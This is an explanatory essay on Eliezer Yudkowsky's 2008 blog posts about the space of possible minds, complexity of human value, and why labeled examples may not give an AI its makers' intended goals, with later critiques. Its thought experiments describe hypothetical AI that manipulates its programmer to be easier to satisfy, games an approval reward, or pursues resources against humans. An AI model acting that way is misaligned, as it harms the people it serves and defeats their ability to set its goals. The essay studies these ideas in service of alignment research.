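# Yudkowsky's 2008 posts on possible minds and the difficulty of specifying human values

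## Friendly AI and the Overcoming Bias posts of 2008

In the summer of 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer on artificial intelligence, published a series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias about what a machine smarter than people might want. He argued that such a machine would not have human goals just because it was intelligent, since human minds occupy a very small part of the range of possible minds. He also argued that showing a machine labeled examples of good and bad things would not reliably give it the goals its makers intended. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, still disagree about both claims and about whether the language models of the 2020s have disproved them.

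Yudkowsky was 28 at the time and worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian nonprofit he had founded in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original purpose was to speed up AI development, but Yudkowsky came to believe that a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any person, could be a serious danger. By the middle of the decade the institute was working on that danger instead. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe its aim in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea of machines that make themselves smarter and then use the added intelligence to do it again. The institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky refers to his change of mind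 in the 2008 post *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, where he lists "Eliezer1996", his younger self, among the people who had hoped that an AI free of human constraints would become virtuous unaided.

Overcoming Bias began in November 2006 as a group blog on correcting biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking, according to its *About* page. It had a few dozen authors, but Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote most of the posts. In March 2009 Yudkowsky founded the community forum LessWrong and used his Overcoming Bias posts as its first content, according to the EA Forum's entry on the site. The LessWrong archive lists fifty posts by him between 20 June and 6 August 2008, about one a day, and many of them rely on terms and parables from earlier posts.

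### What "Friendly AI" meant

The term "Friendly AI" is older than the blog. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length document, Yudkowsky (2001) applied it to AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Friendly AI meant getting such systems to act in ways that benefit humans and do not harm them. The capital letter marks a technical sense. Yudkowsky meant outward behavior that a person would roughly call friendly, however the designers achieved it internally, rather than a pleasant manner or a copy of the human instinct for friendship.

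Friendly AI was hard, in Yudkowsky's account, because the AI had to remain safe across a wide range of ability. An AI that could improve itself might quickly pass the human level and keep improving. A safety measure that worked only because the AI was not very intelligent, or because it believed something false, would therefore eventually fail. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such a system by force, so safety depended on getting its goals right.

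Yudkowsky liked to summarize Friendliness as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He added that the phrase was for his fellow humans and would not be adequate for a young AI. Human listeners fill in a great deal that the words leave out, and much of his writing from 2007 and 2008 is about how much they fill in.

### The posts

With the dates in LessWrong's archive, the main posts are these:

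- 25 June 2008, *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*: the set of all possible minds, which Yudkowsky calls mind design space, is so large that one should resist claiming that all minds, or no minds, have a given trait.
- 26 June, *No Universally Compelling Arguments*: a mind is a physical system, so for any argument at all someone could in principle build a mind that the argument would not persuade.
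- July and August, the metaethics posts, among them *The Meaning of Right* (29 July) and *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (10 August): Yudkowsky sets out what he thinks moral claims mean and what could make them true.
- 4 August, *Anthropomorphic Optimism*: people expect a non-human process to choose the solution they would find acceptable, as some biologists did when they expected evolution to make predators hold back from breeding.
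- 24 August, *Magical Categories*: simple words such as "good" or "smile" conceal complicated human judgments, so a machine that learns them from examples may draw the boundary somewhere its makers never intended.

Yudkowsky announced in a 20 June post, *Heading Toward Morality*, that the subject of the series was morality. The two June posts on possible minds contributed to that subject as well as to the argument about AI.

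Many later readers met the posts in a different order, through the 2015 ebook *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. According to LessWrong's *Rationality* page, it contains 333 of Yudkowsky's essays, edited and rearranged into 26 thematic sequences. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* appeared on the blog a day after *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, but the ebook ends one sequence with the earlier post and puts the later one in the next, along with *Magical Categories*. In another sequence, *Fragile Purposes*, *Anthropomorphic Optimism* comes directly after a post from 2007. The ebook also changed some titles, including *Optimization and the Singularity*, which became *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*.

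### Optimizers, goals and learners

An optimization process is anything that steers the world toward some outcomes over others, whether or not it thinks. Natural selection is one. It had no plan or engineer, yet it produced ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine found in animals, plants and bacteria. The term "optimization process" is better than "intelligence" because it does not suggest a person inside. Yudkowsky (2004) had already said that a Friendly AI would be better described as a "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process".

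A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, which an agent (a system that chooses actions) then tries to make as high as possible. A chess program might score a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Since the program cannot be certain how a game will go, it weights each score by its probability:

expected utility of a move = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the move × score of the outcome)

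If a game-playing program scores a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, a move with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing has an expected score of 0.6. The program chooses that move over one that guarantees a draw, which scores 0.5. A machine that always picks the action with the highest expected score is an expected utility maximizer. The calculation works the same way whatever the scores reward, so if a programmer swapped the 1 and the 0, the same program would play to lose with equal skill.

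People want some things for their own sake (terminal values) and others for what they lead to (instrumental values). *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* illustrates the difference with a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight in the legislature over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents because they value human life. Life is the terminal value, and driving on the right is an instrumental value for the Dexters. A Dexter who saw good accident statistics could stop favoring the right side, but no statistics would make a Dexter stop valuing life.

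The remaining terms come from machine learning. In supervised learning, people give a program examples with the right answers, and the program looks for a rule that reproduces those answers. Suppose the examples are photographs of tomatoes labeled "ripe" or "unripe", and every ripe tomato in them is red and every unripe one is green. These photographs and labels are the training data. The rules "red means ripe" and "anything but green means ripe" both fit the training data perfectly, but only the second classifies a ripe yellow tomato correctly. The training data gives no basis for choosing between them. Whatever makes the program prefer one rule over the other is its inductive bias. Every learner needs some inductive bias, because without one it could not classify a tomato it had not already seen.

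### The kind of AI the posts assume

The machine Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008 combines these parts. Its makers supply a goal, either by writing a definition or by training a program on labeled examples until it can tell good outcomes from bad ones. They connect that goal to a planner, which predicts the results of possible actions and takes the action whose predicted results score highest. The system starts out weaker than its makers and later becomes far stronger, with the same goal still scoring its plans.

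Yudkowsky was partly describing other people's ideas. In *Magical Categories*, he mocks the belief that one can train a classifier on a few good and bad things, connect it to an expected utility maximizer, and be finished. His immediate target was the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had proposed building AI goals from learned recognition of human happiness. Yudkowsky rejected this way of supplying the goal, but he took the idea of a powerful optimizer seriously, and his warnings depend on it.

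They also depend on the machine having nothing in it that would correct a bad goal for its makers. Yudkowsky wrote in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that "The code is not given to the AI; the code is the AI". A human servant given a foolish order can see that it is foolish and come back to ask. Yudkowsky allowed that programmers could build an AI that reviews its own code and hands it back to them, but they would then also have to get the standards for that review right.

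Today's language models are built differently. Developers first train a network to predict a very large amount of mostly human-written text, then adjust its behavior through further training that uses people's judgments, written principles and tasks with checkable answers. Nobody writes out a utility function and gives it to a separate planner, and the model has already learned a great deal about what people want before this further training begins.

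### The burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky had explained why a supplied goal so easily goes wrong, using an imaginary device instead of an AI. The device, called the Outcome Pump, has no mind. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs, so people only experience a history in which the outcome happened. If it is set to keep resetting until a flipped coin lands heads, they see the coin land heads.

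The user can also vary the probability of a reset, using what Yudkowsky calls the future function. If heads has a 99% chance of a reset and tails has a 1% chance, heads survives one time in a hundred and tails ninety-nine times in a hundred, so a fair coin comes up tails at odds of 99 to 1. The future function can also favor larger quantities. If a machine pays out random sums of money, and a payout of $10 has a reset probability of 99.999999% while $100 has 99.99999%, the larger payout is ten times as likely to survive. The pump will tend toward large sums even if the user doesn't know the largest possible sum. The future function acts as a utility function, and the pump is purely an optimization process.

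In the example, a fire traps the user's elderly mother in a building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, cannot go in. The pump cannot interpret English, but it has 3D scanners and some pattern-matching software. The user holds up a photograph of her, has the device identify her whole body, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the center of the building. Then the gas main explodes and throws her broken body high into the air and away from the building. This outcome scores very well on the user's measure because it rapidly increases her distance from the center.

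The device has a safety feature, an Emergency Regret Button. Any future in which the user presses it has a reset probability of nearly 1. This makes the pump very unlikely to produce a future in which the user presses the button, but the user may still have regrets. For example, a burning beam falls from the sky and crushes the user as they reach for the button.

Yudkowsky has the user patch the wish by forbidding outcomes that scatter the building's materials over a wide area, but then the mother falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. He thinks there is no natural end to such patches. A human rescuer foresees that an explosion would kill the woman, does not want her dead, and so never seriously considers it, without needing a list of forbidden methods. To enter such judgments into the pump one at a time, the user would have to judge every possible course of events, which Yudkowsky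 compares to programming a chess machine by storing a move for every position on the board.

Changing the wish to ask that the mother live would still leave out much of what the user wants. She should also be unburned and, preferably, not terrified. Rescue by a giant purple monster is worse than rescue by a firefighter, though much better than leaving her in the fire. It would be acceptable for the family dog to die fetching help, but better if it survived. Would saving her justify the death of a convicted murderer, or the loss of every surviving copy of a Bach fugue? Most people have some answer to questions like these, or at least feel that they matter, but very few would have thought to mention them in the wish.

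Yudkowsky concludes from such cases that no short description captures what people want, a claim now known as complexity of value. He states it in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A human brain is finite, so some finite program would reproduce all of its owner's judgments, but he sees no reason to think that program is small. "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", he writes. A genie would be safe if it already shared all of its user's standards, but it would then hardly need to be told the wish.

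A few failed wishes cannot prove that every short wish fails, and Yudkowsky does not estimate how long the description would have to be. But the thought experiment illustrates how much a speaker leaves unsaid. Yudkowsky had noticed this in 2001, when discussing an imagined AI that is asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the whole solar system into computing hardware to do it. He wrote that everyone who hears the story knows at once that this is unfriendly, because listeners bring their own complicated judgment to it. He was fairly hopeful then, concluding that if designers could build an AI that fully understood the same complexity, they might not have to compromise on the design.

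The parable also depends on the genie being powerful. Yudkowsky exempts genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent", and a pump too weak to set off a gas main might have done no worse than leave the mother where she was. How far the parable applies to AI is a separate question. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note stressing that it concerns the complexity of human values, not whether a superintelligence could understand them.

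## Must intelligent minds agree on what is good?

A machine could understand human values and still not act on them. Many people who thought about AI in the 2000s expected a sufficiently smart mind to work out what is good and then want it. Yudkowsky argued against them by considering first how many different minds are possible, and then what it would take for one argument to persuade them all.

### The map of possible minds

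*The Design Space of Minds-In-General* opens with people asking Yudkowsky what AIs will be like. He calls this a trick question because it treats AIs as a natural group, like humans. Two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, which at least share the enzyme ATP synthase.

Yudkowsky pictures mind design space as a sphere containing nested regions. All humans fit in a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ much in their basic design. An ellipse around the dot contains "transhuman" minds, which may be far smarter than we are but would still be recognizable to us as people. A larger "posthuman" region contains whatever those minds might grow into. The rest of the sphere contains all other possible minds, including AIs too strange to count even as posthuman. The sphere sits inside the larger space of optimization processes, with the earliest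 natural selection near the bottom.

The counting argument covers only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less, about 125 gigabytes. There are roughly 2^1,000,000,000,000 such specifications, a number with some 300 billion digits. A claim that all minds have some trait therefore has that many chances to be false, since a single exception refutes it, and a claim that at least one mind has the trait has as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky therefore warns against claiming either that all minds have a trait or that none do. He thinks people are tempted to make such claims because they imagine themselves in the mind's place, which is also the habit behind anthropomorphic optimism.

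Phil Goetz, a commenter, accepted that the space of possible minds is very large but called the ATP synthase argument invalid, because very different things can share a building block. Every English document contains the word "the", but that does not make *Hamlet* more like an English restaurant menu than like a Russian novel. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky's point was about history, since evolution locks in whatever other parts come to rely on and AI designers are under no such constraint. That is a fair reading, but Goetz is right that a shared molecule is poor evidence that two things think alike. Humans share ATP synthase with petunias, which do not think. An AI that plans and uses language could resemble a person in the ways that matter here without sharing any of our biology.

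### What the count shows

The word "chances" in the counting argument is imprecise, because some claims cannot have exceptions. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. That result still holds when we consider 2^1,000,000,000,000 programs. Yudkowsky allows for such cases by limiting his claim to logically consistent properties. But someone who thinks that intelligence implies goodness can then say that a brilliant and ruthless mind is also logically impossible. Yudkowsky can't refute them by counting specifications, so he needs his second argument, about minds as physical systems.

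The count also doesn't show which minds are likely. A claim about "most minds" depends on how much weight each mind gets. Suppose every string of 1 to 10 bits describes a mind. If all the strings count equally, about half of them have the full 10 bits, because each extra bit doubles the number of strings. If instead a string of length L gets a weight of 4^-L, longer strings count for much less. The 2^L strings of length L then have a combined weight of 2^L × 4^-L = 2^-L, so about half of the total weight falls on strings of a single bit.

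| Length in bits | Number of strings | Share if all count equally | Share if each has weight 4^-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.2% | 25% |
| 9 | 512 | 25% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 50% | 0.1% |

Both columns contain the same strings, but a typical "mind" is long in one and short in the other. Neither weighting is correct for AI, because people don't build AIs by picking bits at random. The relevant minds are the ones that people's methods actually produce.

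Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in 2023 that training reaches only a narrow region of mind design space, so the size of the whole space is poor evidence about the AIs that people will build. Developers train today's language models mostly on human writing, and nearly all possible minds would never come out of that process.

Nora Belrose and Pope made a related argument in 2024 against counting the goals that a trained AI might secretly have. They pointed out that the same kind of counting would predict that machine learning fails. Suppose a program has to sort objects into two classes using ten yes-or-no features. There are 1,024 possible objects, and a trainer labels half of them. Then 2^512 rules fit every label, and the great majority of them get about half of the other objects wrong. Anyone who considered all these rules equally likely would expect the program to do no better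 than a coin toss on new objects. Real learners often do much better, because their inductive bias strongly favors some rules over others.

Defenders of counting arguments can reply that they should count something else, such as the possible settings of a network's internal numbers, and weight each by how easily training would find it. This is a sensible repair, but the argument then depends on how training works, which has to be settled by experiment. They can also reply that a narrow region of possible minds need not be a safe one. Human writing contains the words of torturers as well as nurses, and a network that predicts it well must be able to imitate both. Whether models trained this way pursue human values is a separate dispute.

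Pope's objection does not refute Yudkowsky's 2008 post, mainly because Yudkowsky claims so little in it. He does not claim that an AI will be a random draw from the sphere, and his warning against generalizing applies equally to anyone who says that no AI could share human values. The objection is stronger against a common later argument based on the map, that the human dot is so small that an AI would almost certainly miss it.

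### Arguments and the minds that hear them

*No Universally Compelling Arguments* says there are so many possible minds that, for any given argument, at least one should reject it. Yudkowsky also gives a reason that does not depend on the number of minds. Minds are physical systems, so if one responds to an argument in one way, someone could in principle build another that responds differently.

Yudkowsky writes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments, it is a property of minds". He imagines a mind with a transistor that outputs +3 volts when the mind agrees with some argument. We could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under the transistor. Just when the mind would agree, a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so the mind disagrees. For an argument to persuade every possible mind, a little blue woman would have to appear from nowhere and strangle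 the grey man.

A commenter who leaned toward moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, wanted to give an AI a lot of knowledge about human moral opinions and let it figure out who was correct. Yudkowsky asked what code would run while the AI made that judgment, and where the code would come from. The commenter answered that if we already knew the code, the AI would not be smarter than us. The commenter added that other code, influenced by data, might write it in a way nobody could trace back to the programmer. This explains why people might fail to predict the AI's conclusions, but it gives no reason to expect those conclusions to be good.

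The example of the little grey man is less decisive than it looks, because a moral realist can agree that such a mind is possible and still call it broken, like a calculator wired to give the wrong answer to one sum. The realist claims only that no mind in good working order would reject a sound moral argument.

Yudkowsky uses the example of a barrel to show that two minds can reason correctly from the same evidence and reach different conclusions. Someone draws four red balls and one white ball from the barrel. Laplace's rule of succession adds one to the number of reds and two to the number of draws, so the chance that the next ball is red is (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 5/7. Yudkowsky says that another mind could follow the laws of probability just as faithfully and arrive at 2/7, because it started with a different belief about the barrel. It might have been certain, for instance, that the barrel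 held six red and six white balls and that nobody was putting any back, in which case two of the remaining seven balls would be red. Neither mind could have started with no beliefs at all. Yudkowsky says that removing every assumption from a mind, in the hope of finding a perfectly impartial reasoner, leaves a rock, which cannot reason.

Chris Hallquist found that some readers took the lack of universally compelling arguments as proof that morality is not objective. He replied in 2013 that if this lack is a problem for morality, it is equally a problem for science. Some possible minds reject modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from "A" and "if A then B". Others expect that whatever has happened often will now stop happening, so they take this method's past failures as a reason to expect it to succeed next time. No argument would persuade such minds that the Earth is billions of years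 old, but the Earth's age is still a fact. Hallquist concluded that we should not reject moral facts just because some minds would never accept them.

A commenter replied that a "universally compelling" argument can mean one that persuades every possible mind or one that persuades every sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. In the second sense, the evidence for quantum mechanics may well be universally compelling. But a sane and intelligent paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, could accept all of physics and still not want to spare human lives. Another commenter suspected that "sane" just meant "persuaded by the arguments we find persuasive", which would make the claim empty.

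The difference between physics and morality can be defined without Yudkowsky's little grey man. Minds that reason badly about the world tend not to get what they want. A mind that concludes it should drink poison because it wants to live will soon be dead, and a mind that expects the opposite of what it has always seen will keep failing at whatever it attempts. But the paperclip maximizer can predict the world as well as anyone, and its indifference to human life does not stop it from making a great many paperclips. This difference is the best support for Yudkowsky's conclusion about AI.

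### Correct heaps and the meaning of "right"

Yudkowsky argued that even if some intelligent minds will never care about what is right, "right" does not just mean "whatever I happen to want". In much of his writing from July and August 2008, he tried to explain why.

*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* is a parable about a species that cares above all about piling pebbles into heaps of the correct size. The Pebblesorters approve of heaps of 23 or 29 but cannot say why. An ancient leader declared 91 correct, and centuries later his people realized he was wrong. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19. The reader may notice that the correct sizes are prime numbers, which the Pebblesorters have missed, and that 91 is 7 × 13 and 1,957 is 19 × 103.

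The Pebblesorters are about to build AI. Some warn that it might prefer heaps of 8, but most find this absurd, since better educated civilizations have always made better heaps and a superintelligence would surely see at a glance that 8 is wrong. A human reader can see this too, yet has no desire to scatter a heap of 8 pebbles. The Pebblesorters have assumed that anyone who can tell which heaps are correct will want to build them.

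One commenter objected that a superintelligence would easily discover the rule about primes, so an AI told to make "correct" heaps would make the right ones. That may be true, but only if its makers had already made it aim at what they meant by "correct". The parable also imagines an ancient AI built to make as many heaps of 91 as possible. It could discover prime numbers in its first second and still go on making heaps of 91.

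In *The Meaning of Right*, posted twelve days before the parable, Yudkowsky says that the human word "right" refers to a fixed and very long list of questions, such as whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, and whether they control their own lives. It also includes whatever moral arguments would change the speaker's mind. Nobody can write down the whole list, just as the Pebblesorters could not state their rule, but its questions still have answers that can be true or false. Yudkowsky compares this to a person whose brain automatically perceives the remainder when a number of objects is divided by 5. To that person, 17 objects would look "2-ish". The objects have no extra physical property of 2-ishness, but calling them 3-ish would be a mistake.

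This is why Yudkowsky says that wanting something does not make it right. If someone gave him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would still be wrong, because "right" refers to the fixed questions and not to whatever he wants at the time. After the pill, something other than morality would control his actions.

*Morality as Fixed Computation* shows why the difference matters for AI design, using a machine whose goal is "Do what I want". The machine's score depends on how much of a thing exists and how strongly the programmer wants it, so twenty units of something weakly wanted score 20, and thirty units of something strongly wanted score 60. If the weakly wanted thing is hard to get, the machine scores higher by altering the programmer to crave something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then supplying that. Yudkowsky compares two calculators. One computes 2 + 3, while the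 other computes what it will itself display when someone presses 2, + and 3, so any number it displays is correct. He likens people asking moral questions to the first calculator and a machine told to "Do what I want" to the second.

Yudkowsky claims that no patch can fix this design. For example, if the machine may not alter the programmer, it cannot even talk to the programmer, since conversation changes people. A later commenter proposed defining the programmer's wants as what they were before the machine was switched on. This would remove the incentive to alter anyone, so Yudkowsky's claim is too strong as he states it. But it would also preserve the programmer's mistakes, and an ancient Pebblesorter who built such a machine would get heaps of 91 forever. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to find the question behind people's current answers, and he admitted he was still working out how.

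He wrote that post in reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had summarized his view as "I should do X" meaning "I would try to do X if I were fully informed". Yudkowsky rejected the summary, and Ord asked where the fixed question comes from. Suppose Mary values only her own pleasure, but certain arguments would lead her to value everyone's. Is her question about her own pleasure or everyone's? Yudkowsky answered that it includes both her present concern and her openness to those arguments, and that the ordinary word "should" refers to the values they would lead her to. This is fairly close to Ord's summary. The main difference is that Yudkowsky excludes changes brought about in the wrong way, such as by a drug, and he has to use his existing morality to decide which ways are wrong.

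Ord also asked about a person whose values change twice. The original person would approve of the first change but be appalled by the final result. Yudkowsky called this progress, adding that the ancient Greeks might be horrified by parts of our civilization. He conceded that hearing the same arguments in a different order might lead people to different conclusions. Wei Dai, another commenter, thought this likely and doubted that people's values would converge at all. If Dai is correct, the word "right" may not refer to one fixed standard even for a single person.

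Other critics said that the theory is moral relativism under another name. Allan Crossman argued that nothing makes one person's set of concerns more correct than another's, except by the standards of those concerns. When Crossman asked why we should choose Yudkowsky's morality over a different one, Yudkowsky replied that the word "should" in the question already refers to some morality. This answer is consistent, but a Pebblesorter could defend heaps of 23 in the same way. Philosophers have also objected that the theory implies that people can know, without looking at anything outside themselves, that their most basic values are right.

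This has little effect on the conclusion about AI. Crossman thought morality might well have an objective basis, but never expected every mind to find it, and agreed that it would be dangerous to build an AI on the assumption that the AI would find it.

### Values that every mind might share

Roko, a regular commenter, made a more direct challenge in the discussion of *Anthropomorphic Optimism*. Roko suggested that if some values are implicit in the structure of the universe, then a significant fraction of possible minds will come close to them. These values would probably leave out much of what people care about, such as romance and raising children. Another commenter, Larry D'Anna, could not see what it would mean for the universe to contain a value, and added that anyone who discovered a cosmic command to torture kittens would surely ignore it.

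Yudkowsky took Roko to be talking about instrumental values, which many minds would share because they are useful for almost any goal. A paperclip maximizer and a cheesecake maximizer would both want to survive and to control as many resources as possible. But each would want its own survival and not the other's, so sharing these values would make them rivals, and each would prefer the other dead even if they negotiated a truce.

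Other commenters have suggested that social life could produce shared values. Agents that live together, can hurt or help one another and must divide scarce resources will need rules, and those rules might come to resemble morality. This is plausible for agents of roughly equal strength, who gain more from cooperating than from fighting. But an AI might earn enough money to buy the hardware for thousands of copies of itself, and would then need others' cooperation much less. The two maximizers might keep their truce as long as neither could win a war, but they would have no reason to include humans in it unless humans could offer or threaten something that mattered to them.

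## Can examples teach a machine what people value?

If a machine will not develop human goals on its own, its makers have to supply them, and an obvious way is to show it examples. Yudkowsky thought people were too confident that this would work. He attributed part of that confidence to a way of thinking that had already misled some biologists.

### Wade's beetles

Before 1966, biologists including Vero Wynne-Edwards and Warder Allee believed that predators hold back from breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. But when some foxes have fewer cubs, the rabbits they leave uneaten also feed the cubs of foxes that don't hold back. The biologists appealed to group selection, arguing that restrained populations would die out less often and send colonists into the territory of populations that had crashed.

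It is possible but difficult for animals to evolve restraint that benefits their neighbors. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, an earlier post by Yudkowsky, gives the condition as C/B < F_ST, where C is the fitness an animal loses through restraint, B is the fitness its neighbors gain, and F_ST is the average relatedness between neighbors. If restraint lowers a fox's fitness by 0.1 units and raises its neighbors' by 0.5, relatedness has to exceed 0.2. In one simulation the post cites, restraint reduced fitness by 3%, groups had 25 members, and restrained and selfish animals coexisted. Doubling either the fitness loss or the group size left only selfish animals.

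Michael Wade bred flour beetles in groups in a laboratory and repeatedly selected the groups with the fewest adults. After nine rounds, these groups averaged 20 beetles, compared with 178 in groups he had selected for large size, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. By Yudkowsky's account, the adults had evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than to restrain their breeding.

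*Anthropomorphic Optimism* explains why nobody had proposed that. It describes the brain as a search process that produces options its owner would rank highly. Someone whose tribe faces a food shortage might suggest one child per couple. They would not think of suggesting that everyone have as many children as possible and eat each other's daughters. The brain saves effort by never generating such options. But natural selection doesn't use a human ranking, and a gene for eating other beetles' young spreads more easily than a gene for having fewer of one's own.

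The biologists started from an outcome they found beautiful and then looked for an evolutionary reason to expect it. They did not claim that evolution thinks like a person, and reasoning this way hid the mistake even from them.

One reader, in a comment titled *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, objected that the experiment supports group selection, because the groups stayed small. Another replied that Yudkowsky had never denied that group selection could work. The first reader's point makes the example more relevant to AI, because Wade selected for groups with few adults and got them, but by a method no one had in mind.

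### Hibbard's plan

Bill Hibbard, whom Yudkowsky criticizes in *Magical Categories*, wanted to make machines love people. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he argued that rules such as Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics are always ambiguous, and worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He preferred giving machines emotions to giving them rules. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire this learned recognition into a more complex machine as its reward, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine had been doing.

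Hibbard warned that a machine rewarded for maximizing average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. He suggested a mother's love for each of her children as a better model.

In a 2006 draft of a book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether the trained recognizer would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human. If it did, a superintelligence with that reward might cover the galaxy in molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this a contradiction because the scenario requires a machine that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a smiley face from a person.

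Yudkowsky (2006), in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that Hibbard was measuring an AI's stupidity by how far it departed from what Hibbard himself wanted. A young AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so its teachers never get the chance to tell it that such faces don't count. Once it can make them, a vast number of tiny smiles outweighs the teachers' frowns.

Hibbard (2006) replied nine days later, pointing out that people constantly rely on agreeing about what things are. He argued that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify as they do, and almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face is not a human. Yudkowsky had distinguished telling two things apart, which any competent machine can do, from putting them in the classes a person would choose. Hibbard accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than his own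 "recognize".

By then he had dropped the hard-wiring. In a 2004 version of the plan, the machine would keep learning what happiness is, and people's agreement would be its reward. Yudkowsky objected in *Magical Categories* that this machine would mass-produce whatever it classed as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!", perhaps about hydrogen atoms, because those are easy to make. The example is silly, but a reward for agreement does reward every way of getting it, including bad ones.

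In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that his 2001 plan had a closely related fault, because the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. Yudkowsky's "Do what I want" machine alters its programmer for the same reason. Hibbard still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong, and now also moot. He later told Muehlhauser, in the interview *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, that a utility function expressing human values would be very complex to compute. This is much closer to Yudkowsky's view than the 2001 plan was.

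### The tank story

*Magical Categories* illustrates the problem with a story about the US Army. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network also correctly classifies all 100 photographs they kept out of training. But when the Pentagon runs its own tests, the network does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

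Yudkowsky said he had never found an original source and that the story might not be true. Commenters looked for one and mostly found more retellings, in some of which the network relied on film exposure or the time of day. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told a version in 2011. The computer scientist Ed Fredkin recalled, about fifty years later, suggesting that a network might have picked up on a difference in lighting, but his suggestion is not evidence that one did. The story is probably a legend that grew out of a reasonable worry.

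The statistical point doesn't depend on it. Success on held-back examples is evidence about new cases only if the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. All 200 photographs shared the same flaw, so testing on the second hundred could not reveal it.

Hibbard considered the tank network simply a failure of intelligence, with no bearing on whether an intelligent machine would be friendly. Yudkowsky replied that a planet-sized network given the same photographs would have failed in the same way. He added that if the researchers had wanted a weather detector, and the network had learned from the same photographs and labels to detect tanks, they would have called that stupid as well.

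### How many concepts fit the labels

In this argument, a concept is any rule that sorts every possible image into "yes" or "no". A black-and-white image two pixels wide and two pixels high has four pixels, each either black or white, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible images. A concept gives each image a yes or a no, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible concepts.

Now suppose a teacher labels ten of the images. Six remain unlabeled, and 2^6 = 64 concepts agree with all ten labels but differ on the other six. For any one of those six images, the answer is yes under 32 of these concepts and no under the other 32. So even with well over half of the images labeled, the labels alone give no basis for predicting the next one.

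*Magical Categories* uses images 256 pixels on a side:

| Image size | Pixels | Possible images | Possible concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 2^4 = 16 | 2^16 = 65,536 |
| 256 × 256 | 65,536 | 2^65,536 | 2^(2^65,536) |

The number of possible images in the second row has 19,729 digits. A learner with no inductive bias would need a label for every one of them. Yudkowsky concludes that supervised learning is "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias", and that a machine's bias may not match what its user intends.

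Phil Goetz objected that Yudkowsky's argument, if followed through, would mean neural networks could never work. He argued that some classifiers are better than others even when all of them fit the labels, and that the most obvious way to choose is to prefer the simpler one. Belrose and Pope later made much the same objection to arguments that count possible goals.

One commenter replied that it isn't obvious whether "tank" or "cloudy" is the simpler concept, and that soldiers and a solar power company would want different answers anyway. Another said that simplicity depends on the machine. On a computer with an advanced graphics card and an obsolete processor, a 3D animation might be easier to program than a basic sorting routine.

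Goetz is right that a preference for simplicity rules out a huge number of absurd concepts, but it can't choose between two equally simple concepts that fit the examples equally well. Suppose the teacher labels only the eight small images whose two top pixels match. "The top left pixel is black" and "the top right pixel is black" then fit the labels equally well and are equally simple, yet they disagree about all eight remaining images.

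### Smiles, galaxies and molecular smiley faces

Yudkowsky applies this to Hibbard's plan with two small datasets. In the first, the teacher labels three smiles as positive and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car as negative. The second contains eleven new things the AI meets after becoming superintelligent, including one more smile, two galaxies, two nanofactories (machines that build things molecule by molecule) and two molecular smiley faces. One concept that fits the first dataset counts only the new smile as positive, while another also counts the two smiley faces. The first concept is correct because it is the one the teacher wanted, not because of anything in either dataset.

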